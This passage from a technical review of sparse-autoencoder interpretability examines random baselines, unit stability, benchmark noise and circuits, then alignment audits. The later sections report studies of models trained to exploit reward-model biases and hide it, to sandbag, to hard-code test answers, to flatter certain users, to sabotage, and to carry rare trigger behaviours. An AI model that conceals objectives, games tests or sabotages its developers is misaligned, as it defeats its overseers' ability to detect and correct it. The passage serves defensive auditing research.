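| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs. Its headline probing result of 0.69 comes from the baseline with fixed atoms, and its headline editing result of 0.73 comes from the one with nearly fixed atoms, but neither baseline does well on both tasks. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 one-unit probing comparisons and in 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines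 perform as well as the fully trained SAEs.

The fully trained SAE had an average description score of 0.90 for readability, and the version with nearly fixed atoms had 0.88. The small difference makes sense because a unit's encoder weights determine when it is active, and in this version they can change freely. Fixing the encoder at random weights reduced readability much more, with only about 30% of units scoring above 0.7.

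Training can also change the nearly fixed atoms substantially. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Sanity Checks* describes the adjustments as vanishingly small, which understates how much the atoms can change. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 lowers the maximum cosine with a perpendicular direction to 0.31, and probe accuracy and the editing score then fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

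These baselines are good evidence that an SAE can score highly without having found the right atoms. But description scores are clearly lower when the encoder is random, so the baselines don't show that training is irrelevant to readability.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. It trains SAEs on transformers with random weights; transformers are the networks behind most current language models. Automated scores did not distinguish the resulting units from those learned from trained transformers.

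A plausible reason is that even a random network turns each word into a distinctive pattern of activations. An SAE can learn a unit for that pattern, and a unit that responds to one word is easy to describe. But the description gives information about the text rather than about anything the network has learned. An auditor therefore needs a random network as a baseline to identify what the trained network learned.

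### Splitting and absorption

Description scores can also be high when the units divide a feature in an unhelpful way. In splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general unit with several specific ones. Suppose commas have the representation (1, 0.5), full stops have (1, −0.5), both are equally common, and only one unit can be active at a time. An SAE with one unit does best with the direction (1, 0), which represents punctuation in general and leaves 20% of the squared size unexplained. An SAE with two units can use one for commas and the other for full stops, leaving nothing unexplained.

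Both new units are easy to describe, possibly easier than the general one. But an inspector who finds the comma unit and labels it "punctuation" has missed half the feature. The number of units to look for also depends on the dictionary's size, which the researcher chose.

In absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs address, the general unit remains but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a unit for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if that word has its own unit. Description scoring would rarely reveal this exception, because "lion" would have to appear among the random inactive passages. The first-letter tests that Bussmann and colleagues used on Matryoshka SAEs are better suited to finding such gaps, but they require knowing in advance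 where a unit should be active.

### Do two runs find the same units?

Paulo and Belrose tested seed stability by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the units one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

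Across seeds, 42% of units were shared in SAEs with 32,768 units on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's units appeared in none of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so training more SAEs may never find every unit.

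The cutoff of 0.7 is fairly generous. In the earlier sum-and-difference example, each mixed unit has a cosine of 0.71 with an original one, so both would count as shared even though the code is completely mixed. However, the cosines in the experiment formed a high and a low cluster, which suggests that the percentages don't depend much on the exact cutoff.

Larger dictionaries and more active units per input reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the instability, partly because longer training makes absorption worse but increases the overlap.

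Shared units had higher description scores on average, but some units that appeared in only one SAE were also very readable. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The unit's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague description that scored 0.56. An inspector who reads a single SAE can therefore miss units that a second run would have found, even when description scores are high.

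Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE objective's many local optima, where training can settle. Their experiment doesn't show whether some runs found worse solutions than others or whether several solutions are equally good. Better training could help only in the first case.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about when SAEs trained on different amounts of data agree. Suppose the objective has a single best set of units, apart from their order, and training gets closer to that set as the data grow. Then an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data will come to agree with one trained on all of it. Nobody has shown that real SAEs meet either condition, so the theorem is mainly useful for separating the possible causes of disagreement: too little data, unsuccessful training, or more than one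 best solution.

The table shows the effect of training data by comparing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. "Same partner" is the percentage of units for which the encoder and atom pairings agree, and "shared" is the percentage for which both cosines also exceed 0.7.

| Activations used | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
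|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million activations, so it is a weak indicator of whether the units have stabilized. Description scores didn't rise consistently with more data. They were more often higher when Ghosh and colleagues chose activations far apart from each other instead of sampling at random, but reconstruction got worse.

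Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two units mean the same thing. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, with cosines averaging between 0.4 and 0.6, the unit from the smallest data set responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

These percentages measure the effect of data, not of the seed, and may be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the units have the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of units, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier study that matched units across the layers of a language model, because all of its SAEs shared one seed.

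The amount of training may differ too. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that training used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill only about 2,400 such batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference, so some of the improvement might come from longer training.

Instability may also matter less than the percentages suggest. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that unstable units carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them span similar subspaces in every run. If so, the instability is the rotation problem of linear autoencoders on a smaller scale, and an auditor could make claims about a whole group but not about a single unit in it.

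Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that interpretability research should prioritize consistent units, and Chanin cites their proposed measure, PW-MCC, as a useful addition to existing tests. Training a network to order its units only partly improves consistency. The Ordered SAEs described earlier had more stable early units, but their dictionaries as a whole were not more stable.

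### Units that drop out under paraphrase

Even within a single SAE, a unit may be active on one sentence and inactive on another with the same meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an active unit stays active on a paraphrase of the text. They mainly studied TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and focused on rare units, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

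When the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 units and k from 32 to 128, the proportion of rare units that stayed active fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common units it stayed above 0.95. This difference is partly due to the definition of common units as those active on at least half of all inputs. Such a unit would often stay active even on an unrelated text.

To find the cause, they varied dictionary size and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare units from 0.645 to 0.497, while the averages for the three dictionary sizes differed by at most 0.019. But the effect of k may depend on dictionary size. The largest dictionary averaged 0.570 across the three values of k. If its value at k = 128 was 0.585, as in the main experiment, the two smaller values of k must have averaged about 0.56, so raising k to 128 didn't lower the average there. This is only a rough check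 because the experiments used different numbers of seeds.

Units drop out because TopK selection depends on rank. Suppose k = 2 and three units have scores of 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1, the second unit's activation falls from 2.1 to zero, although its score fell by only 0.1. Consistent with this, 94.1% of the active units closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

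The repair adds a penalty to the training objective. For each unit that is active on the original text, training compares the unit's score a on the paraphrase with B, a soft average of the eight scores just below the cutoff:

penalty = λ × max(0, γ − (a − B)).

The penalty is zero once the unit is ahead of these competitors by the margin γ, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues tried 16 settings and picked the one that worked best on 148 pairs of texts, where it raised the proportion of rare units that stayed active from 0.585 to 0.707. On 1,712 new pairs, the proportion rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error increased by about 1%. The method therefore also improved GPT-2's results on new texts, but the proportion rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

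Another measurement from the same study makes the penalty look less useful for interpretation. Over all active units, the proportion that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The gap between this proportion and the one for a mismatched paraphrase, taken from a different text, grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so the mismatched proportion must have risen from about 0.452 to 0.507. Since most of the gain also appears when the meaning changes, the penalty seems to make units more persistent in general rather than more faithful to meaning.

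The tests also averaged each text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, which was trained to reconstruct single-token activations. The results may therefore not carry over to the single-token activations that inspectors usually read. A unit that tracks a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase removes that word, so a low score is a fault only if the unit's description refers to the text's meaning.

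### Whether benchmarks can tell SAEs apart

Claims that a new SAE design has better units usually rest on SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes description scoring, probing and editing. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of its measures, in part by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random choices. The smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of these repeats. The threshold is that large because both scores are noisy and five repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise.

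| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 data sets, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Description score, 1,000 units | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 data sets, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

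The last two measures failed the audit. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained to predict, say, profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together. It then ablates the units most associated with gender and measures how much this improves the probe on balanced examples. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the units that contribute most to a probe for one profession and measures how much more this damages that probe than the probes for other professions.

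When the tests ablated 500 units, both scores fell during training, so the SAE appeared to get worse. Chanin also used synthetic data with known features to check how well each SAE's atoms matched the true features. With ten units, the usual setting, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the quality of this match. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten units but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten units, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

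Probing did better. Its scores on the synthetic data generally rose with the quality of the atoms, and the version with 113 data sets, from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with raw activations, was the most reliable overall. Probing still can't separate very good SAEs from moderately good ones. With 16 units, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between its atoms and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

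Shuffling the atoms left the description score and the scores from both versions of probing unchanged, but it lowered the editing score from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a useless decoder could therefore get top scores in a study that reports only probing and descriptions.

Chanin couldn't check description scores, the measure closest to readability, against known features, because the features in the synthetic data have no meaning in natural language. Editing was the only other measure the audit didn't check this way. Description scores also failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores, many of them the same measure at different settings. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants: four reconstruction scores, two probing scores on the 113 data sets, and the editing score. On several others,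 a different variant scored best with each seed.

Suppose two designs have description scores of 0.84 and 0.86, each measured on 1,000 units from one trained SAE. The difference exceeds the threshold of 0.016, so the second SAE probably has the higher score. But the second design may not be better, since training either one again with a new seed could reverse the order. With fewer units, even the comparison of two SAEs is doubtful. In Chanin's tests with 200 units, the standard deviation was between 0.005 and 0.012, so the gap of 0.02 between the fully trained and nearly fixed SAEs in *Sanity Checks* could easily be noise.

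The drop in absorption that Bussmann and colleagues found for Matryoshka SAEs is easier to trust than smaller differences because it is far larger than the noise in any of the scores in the table, although Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure. The drop supports the claim that general units have fewer exceptions, which is more informative to an inspector than a small rise in an average description score.

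## What selected units can and cannot support in an audit

An auditor usually has one trained network and a question about it, such as whether a language model treats some users differently. A list of selected units can provide good evidence that something is present in the network, but it is much harder to use the list to show that something is absent.

### The audit, step by step

| Step | What it supports | What it leaves open |
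|---|---|---|
| Fix the data, the ranking rule and the pass marks | An outsider can repeat the selection | Whether the data include the cases that matter |
| Rank the units and choose some | The chosen units explain a stated share of the target on these data | Whether another set would do as well |
| Describe each unit and predict its activity on new inputs | The description is right at a measured rate | Whether the network uses the unit |
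| Ablate the chosen units, and random units for comparison | The chosen units affect the output on these inputs | Whether units with no measured effect are irrelevant |
| Measure the residual | The chosen units miss a stated amount | Whether the missing part is harmless |
| Repeat with another seed | The result doesn't depend on a single run | Whether the result is correct |

An auditor should write down the ranking method before seeing the results, because someone who tries five rankings and reports the most striking one can probably find something odd in any network. The plan should also include details that look minor, such as how to scale the data, how to break ties, and which value replaces an ablated activation.

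Comparing the chosen units with random ones can change the conclusion drawn from an ablation. Suppose ablating 20 chosen units lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and ablating 20 random units that are active about as often lowers it by 9. Only the 3-point difference supports the claim that the chosen units matter more than the random ones. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the units' contributions need not be additive and another unit may carry the same information.

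Retraining with a new seed tests different things depending on which network the auditor retrains. In an audit of a language model, the auditor retrains only the SAE. A unit that doesn't recur may be an accident of the original SAE, but its effect is still real if ablating it changes the language model's behaviour more than ablating the random controls does. Failure to recur is more damaging to a claim such as "the model has three units for legal language", because the number may depend on how one SAE happened to divide the feature. If the autoencoder is itself under audit, retraining produces a different network, so the repeat only shows whether the finding extends to other networks trained in the same way.

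When tests support the descriptions and ablation results, the auditor can claim that the network responds to a feature and that this response affects the output. An auditor who finds no unit for a feature can't conclude that the network doesn't use it. The information might be in the residual, spread over several units, or in a unit that was inactive on the chosen data or ranked too low to be examined.

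### Why a reconstruction cutoff is the wrong threshold

Financial auditors call an omission material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Ranking methods instead tend to ignore units that fall below a reconstruction cutoff, such as the tolerance in OLS, even though such a unit can matter a great deal.

Selecting units by average energy can discard a unit that matters on rare inputs. Suppose a code has eleven units whose contributions are at right angles to each other, so their squared sizes, or energies, add up. Ten units contribute an energy of 1 on every input. The eleventh also contributes 1 when active, but it is active on only one input in 1,000. Dropping it loses about 0.01% of the average total energy, so a cutoff that keeps 99.9% would discard it. Yet it contributes one eleventh of the energy on the inputs where it is active. If it responds to a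 trigger word that makes the model write insecure software, an auditor who inspects only the selected units would miss it.

A stricter cutoff is impractical. Keeping the unit would require a cutoff above 99.99% of the variance, but the fully trained SAEs in *Sanity Checks* explained only 85%. The unexplained 15% could include about 1,500 units as small as this one.

An auditor can score hidden units by their effects, ablating each unit, measuring the change in some harmful outcome on each input, and averaging the changes. But a plain average dilutes rare effects. If a unit raises the probability of insecure code by 0.8 but is active on only one input in 1,000, its average effect is 0.0008. It would rank below a unit that raises the probability by 0.001 on every input. Giving the rare inputs 100 times the weight raises the first unit's score to 0.08, while the second unit's score stays near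 0.001. However, someone has to choose the weights, and they can't give extra weight to inputs they haven't thought of.

The data must also include the rare inputs. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance that the eleventh unit is never active. With about 3,000 inputs, the chance falls to 5%. Collecting the 50 active passages that a typical description test uses would take around 50,000 inputs. An auditor who suspects a trigger can write inputs that contain it, which makes the unit much easier to find and describe. But a 95% cutoff would still discard the unit even if half of the inputs contained the trigger, because its share of the energy would rise only to 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%.

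The auditor can also keep the residual as an error term e, writing the original activation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the units' reconstruction. Adding e back preserves the network's normal behaviour, so the auditor can ablate a unit without also introducing reconstruction errors. Ablating e shows how much the behaviour depends on what the units miss. In the example, if the auditor keeps ten units, e is zero except on one input in 1,000. Its average size is negligible, but sorting the inputs by the size of e puts the important ones first. Real residuals don't separate the inputs this cleanly, because SAEs miss something on nearly every input.

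Letting more units be active also shrinks the residual, but Huang and colleagues found that it can make rare units drop out more often when the input is paraphrased. When they raised the number of active units (k) from 32 to 128, the reconstruction error of their largest GPT-2 dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. They left units active less than 0.5% of the time out of their averages for rare units because there were too few examples to measure them well. A unit active on one input in 1,000 would therefore be left out.

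### Circuits built from selected units

Auditors often want to attribute a behaviour to a group of units rather than a single one. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that it isn't enough to show that ablating the circuit damages the behaviour. They also ask whether the same parts matter across examples of a task (consistency) and whether ablating the circuit damages its own task more than others (specificity).

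One study tested five language models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. Each task had 1,000 examples, each paired with an altered version that had a different answer. The researchers scored each part of the network by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by a gradient that estimates how strongly the activation affects the correct answer's log-probability. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

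They then ablated the circuit on 200 separate examples. For comparison, they ablated random parts from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type, and the circuits of the other five tasks.

The results depended on how finely Li and Subramani divided the network. Circuits made of large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) were consistent but not specific, and using single neurons made them fairly specific but no longer consistent. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE units in Gemma-2-2B, using a public SAE with about 16,000 units for each of the model's 26 layers. In the table, consistency is the proportion of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

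| Parts of the circuit | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Large components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE units | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

SAE units were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with SAE units. But the SAE circuits left less to inspect, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242 neurons.

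Low consistency limits what an auditor can claim about a published list of units. On average, more than 80% of the SAE units that ranked highly on an example were missing from the task's circuit. Many of the missing units may have had tiny scores, since the top 10% contained over 1,000 units per example, but the pattern was similar when fewer or more units were selected.

The SAE circuits were also only partly specific to their tasks. On addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31% of the original accuracy. Ablating the task's own circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the multiple-choice tasks. On Boolean logic, the model was only 51% accurate before any ablation, which is about chance, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

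In the remaining task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Ben met before Ann gave the key to" with the right name. Ablating the 256 SAE units that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared units encode the sentence template, while the units that select the name vary between examples. Some of the difference may arise because the second ablation removed many more units at once. Even so, an auditor who kept only the shared units would have kept units whose ablation did not change accuracy.

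These experiments kept the error term, which mattered because the SAEs left 6–53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani calculated the error terms on the original input and held them fixed. After an ablation in an early layer, the error terms in later layers still carry information from the unablated network, so the experiments may underestimate the damage.

The ranking rule also belongs in the plan because, for large components in this study, changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts found in either circuit), while circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice between zero and mean ablation mattered less. The main conclusions for components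 and neurons held either way, although mean ablation raised the average specificity of neuron circuits from 29.4 to 36.1 percentage points.

### The hidden-objective exercise

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether four teams of auditors could find a language model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The model had learned from synthetic documents that reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, favour certain odd habits. It had also learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

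Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So a blind audit can succeed, but the result doesn't show how much SAE units contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that auditors vary in skill, can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and are too hard to recruit in the numbers needed for statistically meaningful results.

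Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly replicated the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They note that the SAE in the original exercise was trained on the synthetic documents. This probably helped, because an SAE trained on descriptions of the biases is more likely to develop units for them. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might not include the right documents in the SAE's training data.

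Other kinds of access could also have exposed the objective. Someone who could search the training data would have found documents describing the biases. Control over the prompt format would have helped too. One technique has the model continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant. In the original model, 11.4% of these continuations revealed information about the biases, so ten samples have about a 70% chance of including at least one that does. Having the model write the user's next message worked in only 1.2% of samples, so reaching the same chance would take about 100. Neither technique requires SAE units or any other access to activations.

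Both techniques failed on the replicated model, where internal evidence would have been more valuable because the model had been trained more effectively against disclosure. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B model. They summed each unit's activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, over all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the top 20 units. One of these was active both when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote, and on the synthetic documents that described the biases.

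This is a promising lead, but it would have been hard to interpret in a blind audit. In the original Llama model, the same unit responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. The replication's opening summary nevertheless describes it as related to reinforcement learning. An auditor with a description based on ordinary text might well have ignored it. The researchers already knew the objective and selected units on data designed to bring it out. They say they don't know whether the unit would have helped an auditing team. The observations also show only when the unit is active, so an ablation would be needed to establish whether the model relies on it to exploit the biases.

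### Automated auditors and later tests

Language models can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can use them to compare tools. Anthropic built an agent that investigates models using chat, searches of the training data, and interpretability tools. It solved the hidden-objective exercise in only 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both important for success. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same exercise, so the results may not carry over to other models.

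AuditBench is a broader test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to disclose it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

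The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied opening passages for the audited model to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three required access to activations. SAE units gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, which differed in how they had learned the behaviour and how they had learned to hide it.

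SAE units helped in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues highlight. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE units. The units pointed towards AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed up with questions about AI policy. A difference this large would occur by chance in less than 1% of single comparisons, but the benchmark has 56 models, which gives more opportunities for one to occur by chance. Three other tools did better than SAE units on this model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

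In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, and the agent missed this despite having relevant evidence. One of the model's active SAE units was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have done better, so the benchmark measures how useful SAE units are to this particular investigator.

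The rare-unit problem probably contributed too. The SAE tool collected activations from 50 generic prompts, and a unit active on one prompt in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of being active on any of them. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Neither SAE units nor any other activation-based tool helped the agent find this behavior. Generic prompts would rarely mention working at Anthropic, so a unit for that information would rarely have been active. Having the model write messages from users let the agent succeed in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the targeted inputs it needed.

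These results don't show that prompting is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The 56 models learned their behaviours through narrow additional training. Behaviours learned this way may leave clearer traces than those that emerge over the whole of training, which would make the modest results for SAE units more worrying. On the other hand, an SAE trained on the original Llama model may lack units for what the altered versions learned later.

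### What a developer has documented

Anthropic reports that it audited Claude Opus 4 before release and used its automated agents for real audits. Both the investigator, which has interpretability tools, and a second agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found notable behaviours. Anthropic credits the second agent with findings published in the Claude 4 assessment. These findings show that automated auditing was useful in practice, but not that SAE units were.

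Anthropic later tested its own audit procedure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide, so they were easier to catch than the model with the hidden objective. Three successes also don't rule out a fairly unreliable method, since one that catches such models 40% of the time would catch all three in about 6% of trials. The test evaluated the person and the agent together, so it can't show how much SAE units contributed.

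All of these accounts come from Anthropic, which built both the models and the audit tools. Outsiders can't repeat the ranking or ablation steps on Claude without access to its activations, but they can do so on open models, as Li and Subramani did with public SAEs. The AuditBench models, agent and training data are public, as are the replicated model and its data. Outsiders can therefore check how well the tools work on artificial problems, but not what Anthropic found inside Claude.
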